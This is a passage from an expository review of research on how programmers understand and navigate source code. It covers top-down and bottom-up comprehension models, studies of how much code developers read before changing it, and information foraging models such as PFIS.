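A reader can look for distant parts of an explanation by following the calls between functions. Horikawa, Uwano and Yoshioka (2026), in *Identifying Effective Program Comprehension Strategies through Gaze Transitions over Syntactic Elements*, reanalysed eye-tracking recordings to study whether people who do this understand programs better. The students recorded were aged 19 to 21. They read Java programs of 12 to 37 lines and had two and a half minutes to answer a question about each. The paper reports 14 students in one place and 16 in another. The analysis covers 200 attempts,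 of which 119 were successful.

In programs with two methods, successful and unsuccessful readers both looked back and forth between them. They differed in the four programs with three methods, which were main (where the program starts), method1 and method2. Successful readers were more likely to look directly from main to method2 (89% on average, compared with 67% for unsuccessful readers). They were also more likely to follow a pattern that ended with looking from method2 back to method1 and then to main. Horikawa and colleagues interpret this as tracing the execution backwards to check which values one method had passed to another. Unsuccessful readers more often looked back and forth repeatedly between main and method1.

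This comparison is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it rests on only 11 successful attempts and 40 unsuccessful ones, and the two groups were mostly reading different programs. For example, nobody solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so that program appears only among the failures. In two of the four programs, main calls method2 directly, which gives any reader a reason to look from one to the other. Those two programs account for eight of the 11 successes but only 17 of the 40 failures, so the eye movements may partly reflect which program a student was reading. The results are compatible with following calls being helpful, but a convincing test would have to compare successful and unsuccessful readers of the same program.

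### Whether bottom-up reading can work on large programs

Following every call and value amounts to running the program in one's head. Tenenberg objects that this mental simulation becomes unworkable as programs grow. A larger program has more lines to follow, and it can also have far more paths through it. Each independent choice between two alternatives doubles the number of paths, so ten choices in a row produce 1,024 paths and 30 produce more than a billion. Loops and calls add more paths.

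Readers, however, rely on abstractions. Once a reader has recognised the averaging program as a chunk, they can think "this gives the average" without tracing the loop again. If another programmer has put it in a function called average, a new reader may never need to look inside. In Shneiderman and Mayer's model, too, readers replace statements with their meaning and work with the result. Professionals also avoid much of the simulation. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, found that experts modifying a complex Pascal program used bottom-up reading sparingly.

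This reply answers the objection for a reader who only needs to know what a piece of code does. It is less convincing for a reader who has to change the code, because an abstraction omits details and the change may depend on one of them. The programmer who copied the NCHNGE line was already using a correct abstraction, "the number of changes", which saved him from tracing the variable through the program. But to decide whether the number should go up or down, he needed to know about a line in a part of the program that the abstraction had let him skip.

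## How readers combine both directions in large programs

The programmer who copied the NCHNGE line knew what the variable contained but had only guessed what the program used it for. In 1986 Letovsky, one of the two researchers who reported that mistake, published a theory of comprehension that allowed for such gaps. He described programmers as opportunistic processors who read top-down or bottom-up, whichever seems likely to yield more knowledge at that moment.

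### Letovsky's opportunistic programmer

As von Mayrhauser and Vans summarise it, Letovsky's theory has three components: a mental model, a knowledge base and an assimilation process. The knowledge base is what the programmer already knows, including plans, rules of discourse and facts about the application domain. The assimilation process builds the mental model by matching code and documents with this knowledge.

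The mental model has a specification layer that holds the program's goals, an implementation layer that holds its functions and data, and an annotation layer that links each goal to the code that achieves it. Letovsky called an unresolved link a dangling purpose. In the personnel database, "save the data again if anything has changed" is a goal, and the line that adds one to NCHNGE is part of the implementation. The programmer who copied that line did not have the link between that goal and the code.

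*A Multi-level Code Comprehension Model For Large Scale Software* (Vans, 1996) describes Letovsky's study of six programmers, four of them experts, who were recorded thinking aloud as they extended a 250-line Fortran program. As they read, they asked themselves questions and answered them with conjectures, which ranged from guesses to near certainty. Letovsky distinguished three types. A "what" conjecture about NCHNGE would be that it counts changes, a "how" conjecture that the program decides whether to save by checking if the count is zero, and a "why" conjecture that it does this to avoid saving unchanged data.

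The theory is vague about assimilation, the part that should explain how understanding grows. The claim that readers are opportunistic is also hard to test, because whichever direction someone takes, a researcher can say afterwards that it looked more promising to the reader.

### The integrated model

Von Mayrhauser and Vans argued that programmers need to combine approaches to understand large systems. Their integrated model combines the top-down theory of Soloway and colleagues with Pennington's bottom-up theory. It has a knowledge base and three models of the program, which the reader can build in any order.

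The part of an operating system that decides which job the processor works on next shows how the three models differ. In the program model, a reader knows the statements and the order in which they run, such as one that removes an item from a list and another that checks a timer. In the situation model, the reader knows the algorithm independently of the programming language. The system takes the next job from a queue, runs it, and stops it when its time is up. In the domain model, the reader recognises this as round-robin scheduling, a standard way for operating systems to share the processor among jobs. Pennington's situation model included knowledge of the program's real-world subject, such as cables and buildings. The integrated model moves much of that knowledge to the domain model, although the boundary is not clear.

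Recognising something in the code can make a reader switch models. For example, a reader working through statements sees a swap inside a loop, suspects a sort, and moves from the program model to the domain model. The reader then searches the code to answer further questions, such as whether the order is ascending or descending. If the search leads to code they don't recognise, they go back to the program model and read the statements. A reader may also switch because the evidence for a hypothesis lies at another level. In Vans's field study, a switch immediately followed 266 of 561 hypotheses.

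### Professionals working on industrial code

Vans recorded 11 professional maintenance engineers thinking aloud as they did their own work, in sessions of about two hours each. Four were fixing or investigating faults, two were adapting software, mainly to run on other machines, and two were adding functions. The other three were trying to understand code they had to maintain or wanted to reuse. Each system had at least 40,000 lines of code, and most had 50,000 to 80,000. Two hours is far too short to understand that much code, so Vans chose engineers with different amounts of earlier experience with it.

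The analysis assigned each statement in the transcripts to a type of action and to one of the three models. For example, it classified one engineer's remark, "So clearly what this does is just flip a logical flag", as summarising and storing knowledge in the program model. Words such as "probably" and "I guess" marked a hypothesis. The analysis recorded a switch whenever two consecutive actions belonged to different models.

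The 11 engineers switched 1,502 times in about 3,800 actions, or once every two or three actions. They made all six possible kinds of switch. Theories that assume programmers read in only one direction don't describe this behaviour well.

The level people worked at depended on how much code they were dealing with. The table breaks down the actions Vans counted by model. A module is a self-contained part of a program.

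| Code to understand | Engineers | Domain model | Situation model | Program model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 3 | 16% | 29% | 55% |
| Several modules | 3 | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| A whole program | 3 | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| A system | 2 | 57% | 21% | 22% |

This is to be expected if nobody can read a large system statement by statement, but the groups also differed in ways other than size. Two of the three people working on one module were the only participants who did not know the application domain, so they had little knowledge from which to build a domain model. Both engineers who were adapting software were in the bottom two rows, and their task required less knowledge of individual statements. The top row also shows that although the systems were large, participants did not always read a large amount of code.

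Familiarity with the code seems to have reduced switching. Engineers with little experience of their code switched 175 times on average, those with some experience 122 times, and those with a lot 104 times. The less experienced people also performed more actions, but this doesn't explain the difference, because they switched after 46% of their actions, compared with 33% for the most experienced group. Vans suggests that people who know the code have already connected the levels and need only fill in what is missing.

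The differences between tasks are less clear. The two people adapting software both spent 67% of their actions in the domain model, while those working on faults averaged 33%. The two adding functions spent 12% and 36%. Both knew their domain and language well, but the one at 12% had worked on the code for years and was concentrating on parts he had recently changed. He probably already had a domain model and didn't need to mention it. This is a general problem with think-aloud data, because people may say little about what they already understand well.

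### One engineer's search for a fault

*Program understanding behavior during corrective maintenance of large-scale software* (Vans, von Mayrhauser and Somlo, 1999) gives a more detailed analysis of the four engineers who worked on faults. One was tracing a fault in a client-server system, in which programs on one computer request services from another. He knew this kind of software well and had worked on the code before, but knew its language, Pascal, less well.

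The programmer started in the domain model, with the hypothesis that something was wrong with how the server handled addresses. He confirmed a guess about a file, then spent 22 actions trying to locate the error. To continue, he had to know what one procedure did, so he switched to the situation model and worked that out in ten actions. He then returned to the domain model with a more specific idea about the error, and went back to the situation model to look for its cause. Up to this point, he had formed no hypotheses about individual statements.

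Then he noticed that a variable's contents were being cut short, and he set out to learn why. He formed another domain-level hypothesis about the error and pursued it for 104 actions. He now needed the program model as well. He guessed how the variable was structured but dropped the guess without checking it, then dropped three more guesses about the error. Next he used the situation model to work out what the variable was for, and he found the answer. His second guess about its structure was wrong. He went on to examine the order in which statements ran and the values they produced, again returning to the other two models, and eventually abandoned the domain-level hypothesis with which he had begun this part of the search.

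The beginning of this search looks like Brooks's theory, with a general hypothesis leading to more specific ones. The search departed from the theory when an unexpected detail in the code raised a new question, and the engineer looked for the answer at whichever level seemed likely to have it. He also gave up hypotheses much more readily than Brooks expected. Together, the four engineers abandoned 93 of their 206 hypotheses, confirmed 83 and found 30 to be wrong.

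Vans and colleagues also sorted these hypotheses into Letovsky's types. There were 112 about what something was and 85 about how it worked, but only 9 about why. The engineers may not have cared about the reasons for the design, or may have had no way to find them. Either way, they were fixing faults while many purposes were still dangling, the kind of gap that led to the mistake with NCHNGE.

### Whether the model could have been wrong

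The integrated model predicts that programmers switch in both directions, which observation could have disproved. Vans points out that people working purely top-down would never switch upwards from the code, and people working purely bottom-up would never switch downwards from the domain, but the engineers did both. An experiment published in 1997 also refuted the idea that comprehension is exclusively top-down or exclusively bottom-up, and led to another model in which readers use both strategies within a single episode.

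But this test was easy to pass. Brooks had acknowledged that people sometimes read bottom-up, and Pennington's best readers moved back and forth between the code and the cables it dealt with. A few switches in each direction are enough to refute the theory that programmers read in only one direction, but hardly anyone held that theory. The switches are much weaker evidence for the integrated model, because it allows any of its three models to become active at any time and does not specify how often this should happen.

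The large number of switches also gives the integrated model little support. The 11 engineers switched 1,502 times in total, but they would have switched more than 2,000 times if each had performed the same actions in random order. They stayed in one model for longer than chance would predict, and the integrated model doesn't explain for how long or why. Vans and colleagues compared the four fault-finders' sequences with chance and found many statistically significant transitions, but a transition can be significant because it is rarer than chance would predict. For example, the engineer with the client-server fault moved directly from the domain model to the program model about 14 times, when a random order would have produced around 40.

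The counts also depend on categories that came from the model. Analysts had to place every action in one of three models, so the study could not have found a fourth level or found that two of the three were really one. The boundary between the domain and situation models is especially doubtful, because the coding guide assigns questions about the application area to the situation model even though knowledge of that area is supposed to belong to the domain model. If another analyst drew this boundary differently, some of the switches would no longer be counted.

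The model would be easier to test if it made more specific predictions. One idea from the field study is that people who know the domain but not the code use the situation model as a bridge between the two. Two of the four fault-finders fitted this description. *Program Understanding Behavior During Debugging of Large Scale Software*, an earlier report by von Mayrhauser and Vans on the same four people, shows that one of the two used the situation model in this way. The other mostly went straight from the domain model to the code. This route made up 27% of his switches, while only 5% went from the domain model to the situation model. The report attributes the difference to individual strategy. That may be right, but it doesn't predict which route a programmer will take.

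The sample is too small to separate individual habits from the effects of task and experience. The two reports on fault-finding don't add to it, because their four participants were among the original 11. Vans calculates that an experiment crossing four tasks with three levels of expertise and three levels of familiarity would need 36 groups of programmers, and considers this unrealistic for large software. Vans and colleagues therefore call their conclusions working hypotheses. The evidence is strong enough to accept that professionals move up and down between levels, but not to accept the reported effects of familiarity, task and code size.

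### Layers of a large system

In interviews that Levy and Feitelson published in 2019, experienced practitioners also described understanding a system as a process that works both top-down and bottom-up and never really ends. They described choosing which layers of a large system to treat as white boxes, examining their inner workings, and which to treat as black boxes, knowing only their inputs and outputs. The integrated model largely leaves out this choice.

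The three levels of the integrated model describe the same code in different ways, whereas these layers are different parts of the system. A developer changing how an online shop calculates prices might understand the pricing code at all three levels but know nothing about how the database that stores the prices works inside. If the change makes the shop slow, the developer may have to treat the database as a white box too. Interviews alone can't show how well developers choose which parts to look inside.

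## How much of the code programmers read before changing it

When developers treat part of a system as a black box, they choose not to read the code inside it. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how much code programmers leave unread before making a change, and whether leaving it unread makes those changes worse.

### The systematic and as-needed strategies

*Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) described two ways of preparing for a change. The researchers videotaped experienced programmers as they enhanced a personnel database program, which had between 200 and 300 lines according to later accounts. The study first appeared in 1986 with David Littman as first author, and later papers usually cite it under his name.

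Some of the programmers followed a systematic strategy, tracing how data flowed through the whole program to understand it before they changed it. Others followed an as-needed strategy, reading only the code that seemed relevant to the change. Only the systematic readers made successful changes.

Letovsky and colleagues' explanation is that the as-needed readers, unlike the systematic readers, did not learn how the parts of the program affected one another, so they overlooked interactions between the code they changed and code elsewhere. For example, a reader who traced NCHNGE through this program would learn what the count is for.

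This explanation is plausible, but the programmers chose their own strategies. Better programmers may have been more inclined to read systematically, and might have succeeded without doing so.

### Reading a fifth of a program

Koenemann and Robertson found no systematic readers among their 12 participants, who had 4 to 15 years of programming experience and regularly worked with large programs. Each participant made one of four changes to a 636-line Pascal program that formats text for printing. One task was to add boldface, another was to change the underlining, and two concerned the page headers and footers. The program was well structured but had no comments, and consisted of a short main part and 39 functions and procedures (functions that return no value).

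Participants could look at only one item at a time, such as the code of a procedure, a description of it, or a chart of procedures and their calls. They had to ask for each item, which gave the researchers a record of everything they looked at.

On average, participants opened about a fifth of the procedures, which contained less than a third of the program's lines. Nobody studied more than about half of the code, and one person studied only a tenth. Participants never encountered 24% of the procedures, even as a name in a chart or in other code. The true figure is probably higher, because people often skimmed and could have missed some names.

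About a quarter of the procedures were not opened by any of the 12 people. Most of these were small helpers whose purpose an experienced programmer can guess, such as max, which returns the larger of two numbers. But a few were complex and did important formatting work.

Koenemann and Robertson argue that people read what they believe is relevant, and they distinguish three kinds of relevance. Code is directly relevant if the programmer has to change it or wants to copy from it. Everyone with a boldface or underlining task studied the underlining procedure, and nobody else did. Code of intermediate relevance interacts with the directly relevant code. Participants read it in less detail, and only if they discovered the interaction and thought they needed to understand it. Code and documents of strategic relevance help the reader find other code. Participants used the charts this way early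 on and stopped once they had found the place to make the change.

Programmers who read this way risk missing code of intermediate relevance. They have to notice an interaction before they can investigate it, and the evidence for it may be in code they have not opened.

The three people who had to centre the headers and footers show how quickly experts can narrow their search. They began with an overview of the program, guessed that the procedure page was involved because of its name, and had all reached putfoot, which prints the footer, by their thirteenth step. One of them correctly guessed that there must be a matching procedure, puthead, and added that they didn't really care where the program called it from. All three started writing code as soon as they reached the part they had to change.

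Participants in the study generally did well, but they missed some interactions with distant parts of the program. Readers often miss these when the code that serves one purpose is scattered across a program, which is called a delocalized plan.

### Why the two studies disagree

Koenemann and Robertson attribute the difference to size. Their program was two to three times as long as the personnel database, and they argue that reading everything becomes impractical as programs grow. *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987) also points out that this is true of large systems.

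However, 636 lines is a short program. At one line per second, someone could read it all in under 11 minutes, and the participants spent an average of 28 minutes on their changes. Tracing the data flow would have taken much longer than reading, but the program's length alone does not explain why they left more than two thirds of the code unopened.

The instructions and the procedure probably also affected how much participants read. The researchers advised them to work in an efficient, structured way, which may have discouraged exploration. Participants said that they had worked normally, but they also complained about the overhead of switching between items. The tasks also needed only fairly local changes. To centre the headers and footers, for example, a programmer could change one procedure or put the same code into two others.

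Participants could not test their changes, and Koenemann and Robertson believe that testing would have made most of the missed interactions obvious. If so, their experiment exaggerates the harm that as-needed reading does in ordinary work, where a programmer can run the program, see that something is wrong and read more.

The two results are more compatible than they look. The earlier study linked systematic reading with success, while the later one found that experienced programmers often don't read systematically. Koenemann and Robertson had no systematic readers for comparison, so they could not tell whether wider reading would have prevented the mistakes.

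### Scope over successive tasks

Both studies recorded a single change to an unfamiliar program, but programmers often return to the same code. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck studied 30 professionals in two sessions about a week apart. The program managed the passengers, crew and flights of a small airline. Half the participants worked on a 783-line version in C, and half on an 822-line version in C++, an object-oriented language that lets programmers organise code into classes.

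In the first session, participants studied the program for half an hour and then made a short change, which the researchers did not analyse. They made two more changes in the second session. On average, they opened 75% of the files during the study period, 46% during the first of these two changes and 39% during the second. The decline was steepest for documentation, from 75% to 15%. For files containing the functions' code, the share fell only from 75% to 55%.

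By the end, participants had opened files covering almost all of the program's functions. Corritore and Wiedenbeck conclude that programmers build up a broad view of the program over successive tasks, even if they concentrate on a few parts each time.

This is a useful correction to studies of single tasks, but it is partly due to the study's design. The researchers set aside half an hour for studying the program, which Koenemann and Robertson did not do. They also counted which files people opened, and someone can open a file without reading much of it. Still, being able to view only one document at a time is now a less likely explanation for the earlier result, because these participants had the same limit and looked at a large part of the program anyway.

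C programmers opened 56% of the files on average, and C++ programmers opened 50%. The quality of their changes did not differ significantly. Corritore and Wiedenbeck suggest that classes made it easier to keep a change in one place, so the C++ programmers had less reason to look elsewhere.

### Whether wider reading leads to better changes

Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, tested the claim that systematic reading is unsuitable for larger programs. They gave 38 computer science students a Java lending-library program with 3,600 lines and 26 classes. The first task was to remove every use of the ISBN, the number that identifies a book, and the second was to add e-mail addresses for borrowers. The students used a professional development environment and could run the program. They received the tasks and the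 program together and chose how much to read.

The researchers classified students as systematic if they tried to get an overview before making changes, by reading the documentation or code or by running the program. They identified the strategies from what students said and from activity logs. In the logs, a student counted as systematic if they spent more than a minute per visit on most of the classes they visited early in the first task. The two methods gave the same classification in 75% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by discussion.

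Of the 22 systematic students, 73% solved both tasks correctly, compared with 50% of the 16 as-needed students. The systematic students were slower on the first task (a median of 53 minutes against 39) but faster on the second (59 against 70). Their median for both tasks together was 112 minutes, close to the as-needed students' 107. The early reading may therefore have saved about as much time on the second task as it added to the first.

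Correct solutions came from 16 of the 22 systematic students and 8 of the 16 as-needed students, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result also varied with how the researchers collected the students' thoughts. Among students who thought aloud, 85% of the systematic group and none of the as-needed group solved both tasks. Among those who described their thoughts after each task, the two strategies did equally well. The study is good evidence that some people look for an overview of a program with thousands of lines, but weak evidence that doing so improves their work.

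It also uses the word "systematic" much more loosely than Letovsky and colleagues did. A student who ran the library program and glanced through its diagrams would count as systematic without tracing any data. Part of the disagreement about whether programmers can read large programs systematically is about what the word means.

Robillard, Coelho and Murphy, in *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code* (2004), avoided this problem by choosing a program too large for participants to read in full. Five developers, all students or recent graduates, were asked to change jEdit, a text editor with about 65,000 lines of code, so that users could turn off its automatic backups of open files. The researchers' own solution took about 65 lines in six files. Participants had an hour to investigate the code, with two relevant classes as a starting point, and then two hours to make the change.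 To read the whole program in the first hour, they would have had to read 18 lines per second.

Two developers produced very good solutions, one produced a workable but poor one, and two failed. The two successful developers examined more functions during the first hour than the two who failed. They searched for particular names or followed references from one piece of code to another, and wrote plans listing the functions they intended to change. The two who failed relied more on scrolling and browsing, and their plans were incomplete or vague.

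One developer studied by Robillard and colleagues scrolled past the function that was key to the task, pausing with it on the screen. The word "Autosave" was visible, but the developer showed no sign of noticing it. Robillard and colleagues compare this to inattention blindness, the failure to see something in plain view when one's attention is elsewhere. This is a reason to doubt that figures based on opened files, including Corritore and Wiedenbeck's, measure what people have taken in.

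Robillard and colleagues conclude that developers do better when they investigate methodically, which doesn't require reading everything. The successful developers read as needed, ignoring most of jEdit, but they looked widely enough to learn how the relevant parts fitted together. They also finished the change in about half the time available. That doesn't prove that careful investigation saves time overall, because it excludes the hour everyone had to investigate. The study had five participants and the two least experienced failed, so it can suggest good habits but can't separate their effect from that of skill.

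### What determines how widely people read

How much code a programmer reads may depend more on their goal than on any fixed habit. Singer and Lethbridge, in *Just-in-time-comprehension vs. the Full-coverage strategy*, followed one software engineer for two years from the day he joined a large telecommunications company. They met him every one to six weeks, asked what he had been doing, usually had him draw a map of the system as he understood it, and watched him work for half an hour.

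When the engineer fixed faults, he tried to understand only the code he needed to solve the problem. He worked mainly from the code and from laboratory simulations. When he added a feature, he spent much more time finding out how the existing features worked together, because the new one had to fit in without disturbing them. Besides reading code, he read documents, consulted colleagues and wrote specifications. Singer and Lethbridge call the first approach just-in-time comprehension and the second full coverage, though full coverage meant understanding the system as a whole, not reading all of its code.

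A single engineer using both strategies counts against the idea that programmers are either systematic or as-needed readers by temperament. But one engineer can't establish that programmers generally read narrowly when fixing faults and broadly when adding features. In Koenemann and Robertson's study, the people who added boldface to the text formatter did not read systematically, even though they were adding a feature.

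The engineer also tended to forget the partial models he built while fixing faults once he moved on to other problems. This limits the conclusion that knowledge accumulates from one task to the next. The airline program had about 800 lines and participants returned to it within ten days, but an engineer may not see the same part of a huge system again for months. Corritore and Wiedenbeck suspect that participants did some of the reading in their second session to refresh their memory.

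Tools and the state of the code also influence how much people read. In interviews two weeks after the library experiment, several as-needed students said the development environment had helped them find the affected code without the documentation. They also said the code was tidy, the class names were self-explanatory and the first task only involved removing things. One admitted they should probably have used the documentation more, especially for the last task. Systematic students said they were used to getting a broad understanding first, although some felt they had spent too long on the diagrams.

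Another reason professionals often read little is that understanding the code is not their goal. Roehm, Tiarks and colleagues, in *How Do Professional Developers Comprehend Software?* (2012), observed 28 developers from seven companies at work. The developers tried to avoid having to comprehend code, and where possible put themselves in the position of a user instead. A developer who tries out a feature can learn in a few minutes what the program does, but not which other parts of it depend on the feature's code.

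### The errors that narrow reading permits

Narrow reading works well when a search can find everything that a change affects. One student in the library experiment deleted the line that defined the ISBN and let the development environment report errors wherever other code still referred to it, which located most of the places that needed changing. Eight systematic students but only two as-needed students failed to remove all the affected variables and functions. Karahasanović and colleagues have no explanation for this difference, but a complete list of occurrences may have been more useful for this job than an understanding of the program.

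Adding something is harder, because the code that needs to change doesn't refer to it yet. The library program kept its records in files, and each class with data to store needed its own functions to read and write that data. A student could add an e-mail address to the right window and see it appear there, but fail to store it permanently. Seven students made this kind of mistake in the second task. In that task, as-needed students averaged 0.81 difficulties with the program's classes and their connections, including this one, and systematic students averaged 0.5. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction Letovsky and colleagues would expect.

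Testing can reveal some consequences of narrow reading, such as a missing e-mail address, but not all of them. The jEdit developer whose solution was workable but poor and the two who failed each put almost the whole change into one function. Robillard and colleagues suspect that people who have not investigated enough put new code in the code they understand best. The result may do what the user asked for but go against the program's design.

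Mistakes caused by delocalized plans can also escape testing. In the study by Letovsky and Soloway, the function for deleting a record ended by setting the variable IREC to zero. According to the documentation, IREC held the position of the current record, or zero if there was none. One experienced programmer immediately concluded that the line was there because the record no longer existed.

The real reason for setting IREC to zero after a deletion was in another part of the program. To save time, the search function reused the old position if the user wanted the same record as in the previous command. Setting IREC to zero prevented this, because users of the original program had no reason to access a deleted record. Once users could restore records, the shortcut would have been useful after a deletion too. The line confused another programmer so much that he traced IREC through the code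 until he found out what it did. The experienced programmer's version searched the whole database whenever someone restored a record they had just deleted. It found the right record every time, so an ordinary test would have given him no reason to look further.

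## How programmers choose where to look next

Programmers who read only the code that seems relevant to a change have to judge its relevance before reading it. They make these judgements often. Singh (2015), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predictive Models of Programmer Navigation*, recorded ten graduate students working on their own projects and found that they moved the cursor to a different method about twice a minute.

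### What programmers look for

Ko, Myers and colleagues (2006) observed student developers doing maintenance tasks in a program with nine source files. *How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the students' work as seeking, relating and collecting information. The students looked for code relevant to the task, worked out how the pieces they found were connected, and kept track of those they would need again. To find their way back, they added bookmarks, kept files open in tabs or left a scrollbar in a particular place.

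Navigation took 35% of the students' time, a large share for a program with so few files. The professionals Xia and colleagues recorded spent only 24% of their time navigating, but that figure covers all their work at the computer, including documents and web pages.

Also in 2006, Sillito, Murphy and De Volder catalogued 44 kinds of questions that programmers ask while changing code and sorted them into four groups. The first group is about finding a starting point. For example, someone fixing the headlines in a news reader might ask where the code that displays a headline is. The second group is about code related to that starting point, such as which methods call it. The third is about how several pieces work together, such as how a headline gets from the downloaded file to the screen. The fourth is about how larger parts of the system compare or connect, such as what else a change to the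 headlines will affect.

*Modeling Programmer Navigation* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar order in earlier laboratory and field studies. Developers usually began by searching for a place to start, often with keywords, and then asked how that code related to other code. A screen of code may offer dozens of places to look for the answer. Information foraging theory is an attempt to explain which one programmers try first.

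### Information foraging theory

Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card developed information foraging theory in the 1990s at PARC, a research centre in California. They adapted it from biologists' models of how animals decide where to feed when searching uses energy. *Information foraging* assumes that people, when possible, change their strategies or their surroundings to gain valuable information as fast as they can. Researchers first used the theory to predict which links people follow on the web. If people are well adapted to their surroundings, a researcher can predict their choices from their goal and what is on the screen, without knowing what they are thinking.

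In the theory's metaphor, the programmer is a predator. The other terms apply to code as follows, with examples from a programmer investigating garbled headlines in a news reader.

| Term | Meaning for a programmer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | The information they need | Which code garbles the headlines |
| Patch | A place that may contain it | A method, a file or a list of search results |
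| Link | A way from one patch to another | A click that leads from a call to the method's code |
| Cue | A visible sign of what a link leads to | The word "title" in getTitle |
| Scent | Their estimate, from cues, of the value and cost of following a link | "getTitle looks promising and quick to check" |
| Enrichment | A change to their surroundings that makes the search easier | Bookmarking a method or searching for "headline" |

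Cues resemble Brooks's beacons, which suggest what the code in front of the reader does, but a cue suggests what the reader will find by following a link. The same name can be both a beacon and a cue.

In its simplest form, the theory says that people try to maximise this rate:

```
R = G / (T_B + T_W)
```

G is the value of the information gained, T_B is the time spent moving between patches, and T_W is the time spent within them. A programmer should therefore keep reading a file only while it yields information faster than they could expect to get it elsewhere, counting the time it takes to get there. *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) gives this as the theory's rule for leaving a patch.

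According to *A theory of how developers seek information* (Henley, 2021), the best link is the one with the highest value divided by cost. Developers rarely know either in advance, so they choose the link with the highest expected value divided by expected cost.

Suppose the method on the screen calls two others, getTitle and parseFeed, and finding the fault is worth 10 points. The programmer thinks there is a 30% chance that the fault is in getTitle, which would take one minute to check, and a 60% chance that it is in parseFeed, which would take four. The expected value of checking getTitle is 3 points, or 3 per minute, while that of checking parseFeed is 6 points, or 1.5 per minute. A programmer following the rule would therefore check getTitle first, even though the fault is twice as likely to be in parseFeed.

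This is a sensible choice if the estimates are right, because checking getTitle first, and then parseFeed if necessary, takes 3.8 minutes on average, while the opposite order takes 4.4. But if the fault turns out to be in parseFeed, the programmer chose the worse link despite following the rule, since the true values were 0 points per minute for getTitle and 2.5 for parseFeed.

### Simulating a programmer's path

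*Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers* (Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, 2008) turned information foraging theory into an algorithm called PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent). The algorithm uses a bug report and a program's source code to predict how likely a programmer is to visit each part of the code.

PFIS first builds a graph of the program. The nodes are packages, classes, methods and variables, and the links are every connection a programmer can follow with one click in Eclipse, a widely used development environment for Java. The algorithm then collects the words around each link. It splits compound names, so that getSafeXMLFeedURL becomes "get safe xml feed url", and reduces words to their stems.

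The next step is to estimate scent by comparing these words with the bug report. Each word gets a weight:

```
w = f × log(N / n)
```

Here f is the word's frequency in a text relative to that of the text's most frequent word, N is the number of texts, and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in nearly every text therefore gets a low weight. PFIS compares the word weights for each link with those for the bug report using cosine similarity, which is 0 if the two share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

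Finally, PFIS simulates a crowd of programmers. If a method has two links with similarities of 0.6 and 0.2, three quarters of the programmers there follow the first and one quarter the second. The algorithm repeats this from wherever they arrive, a procedure known as spreading activation:

```
A(t) = α × PS × A(t − 1) + E
```

A(t) lists how much of the crowd is at each place after t rounds. PS contains the probability of following each link, and E marks the starting places, where more programmers enter each round. The number α controls how much of the crowd moves on, and Lawrance and colleagues set it to 1. After 100 rounds the distribution had settled, and they used each place's share of the crowd as the prediction.

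### How well the simulation predicts real programmers

To test PFIS, Lawrance and colleagues recruited 12 professional programmers from IBM to work on RSSOwl, a news reader with 193 class files and about 80,000 lines of Java code. None of them had seen the code before. Each tried to resolve two open reports from the project. One was about a bug that made headlines show the codes for special characters instead of the characters themselves. The other was a request for a feature that would remove old news items.

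The researchers ranked classes by how often each programmer visited them and compared this ranking with several predicted rankings. The table gives the average rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Predictor | Broken feature | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 0.204 | 0.171 |
| Links alone | 0.221 | 0.185 |
| PFIS (words and links) | 0.278 | 0.167 |
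| Combined visits of the other programmers | 0.328 | 0.212 |

All these correlations are low, but even the combined behaviour of the other programmers only weakly predicted what the remaining one would do. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone could therefore hardly do much better. PFIS also predicted visits significantly better than a single colleague's record did on average, though the researchers helped it by supplying the places where the participants had actually started.

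PFIS had no advantage over words or links alone for the missing feature, perhaps because of how the reports were worded. The first report described a symptom in some detail, and one participant had a specific idea of the problem within about two minutes and another within about five. The second report described a feature that did not exist yet, so programmers had to look for a suitable place to add it. Two other participants took 23 and 29 minutes to form a concrete idea of how to do so.

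Lawrance and colleagues also examined moves from one class to another. RSSOwl's 193 classes allow 37,056 such moves, of which PFIS predicted 1,162. These included 42 of the 61 moves that programmers made more than once while working on the broken feature, but only 33 of the 103 for the missing one. The result for the broken feature is impressive but provides little evidence for scent, because the words did not improve the predictions. Links alone had a correlation of 0.477 with how often programmers made each move, compared with 0.46 for PFIS.

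In 2013, the researchers reanalysed ten of the recordings and compared PFIS with a simpler method that ranks places by how closely their own text matches the bug report. On average, PFIS ranked the programmer's actual destination about 22 places higher than the simpler method did for the broken feature, but 15 places lower for the missing one. Even for the broken feature, a list with a 90% chance of containing the next destination would also include about a fifth of the wrong places. In RSSOwl, that is nearly 40 classes, too many for a useful list of shortcuts.

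### Going back to code already read

A much simpler prediction is that programmers will return to code they have just read. Piorkowski and colleagues compared this recency model with several others by recording one undergraduate fixing two bugs, one in the text editor jEdit and the other in Memoranda, a diary program. Each model ranked the methods the student might click on next. No model ranked the correct method first more than 4.1% of the time, but the recency model ranked it in the top ten about half the time. Ranking methods by their similarity to the bug report worked poorly.

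That study had only one student. *An empirical evaluation of models of programmer navigation* (Singh, Henley and colleagues, 2017) partially repeated it with ten participants and seven models, and recency was again the most accurate. Singh's thesis, which describes the same experiment in more detail, reports that about 80% of the participants' moves were to methods they had already visited, which helps explain the result.

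The experiment shows that programmers often return to code they have visited, and recency predicts these returns well. But the model gives every unvisited method a score of zero, so it cannot predict what new code a programmer will discover, the question that matters most in an unfamiliar codebase. The participants were also working on their own team projects, often without a bug report, so Singh left out the model based on word similarity. The experiment therefore does not test recency against scent.

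PFIS also assumes that the programmer's goal stays the same, but programmers often change what they are looking for as they learn more. A later version, PFIS2, allows the goal to change. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) tested PFIS2 on seven months of programmers' daily navigation and reported that it predicted their movements very well.

### Misjudging value and cost

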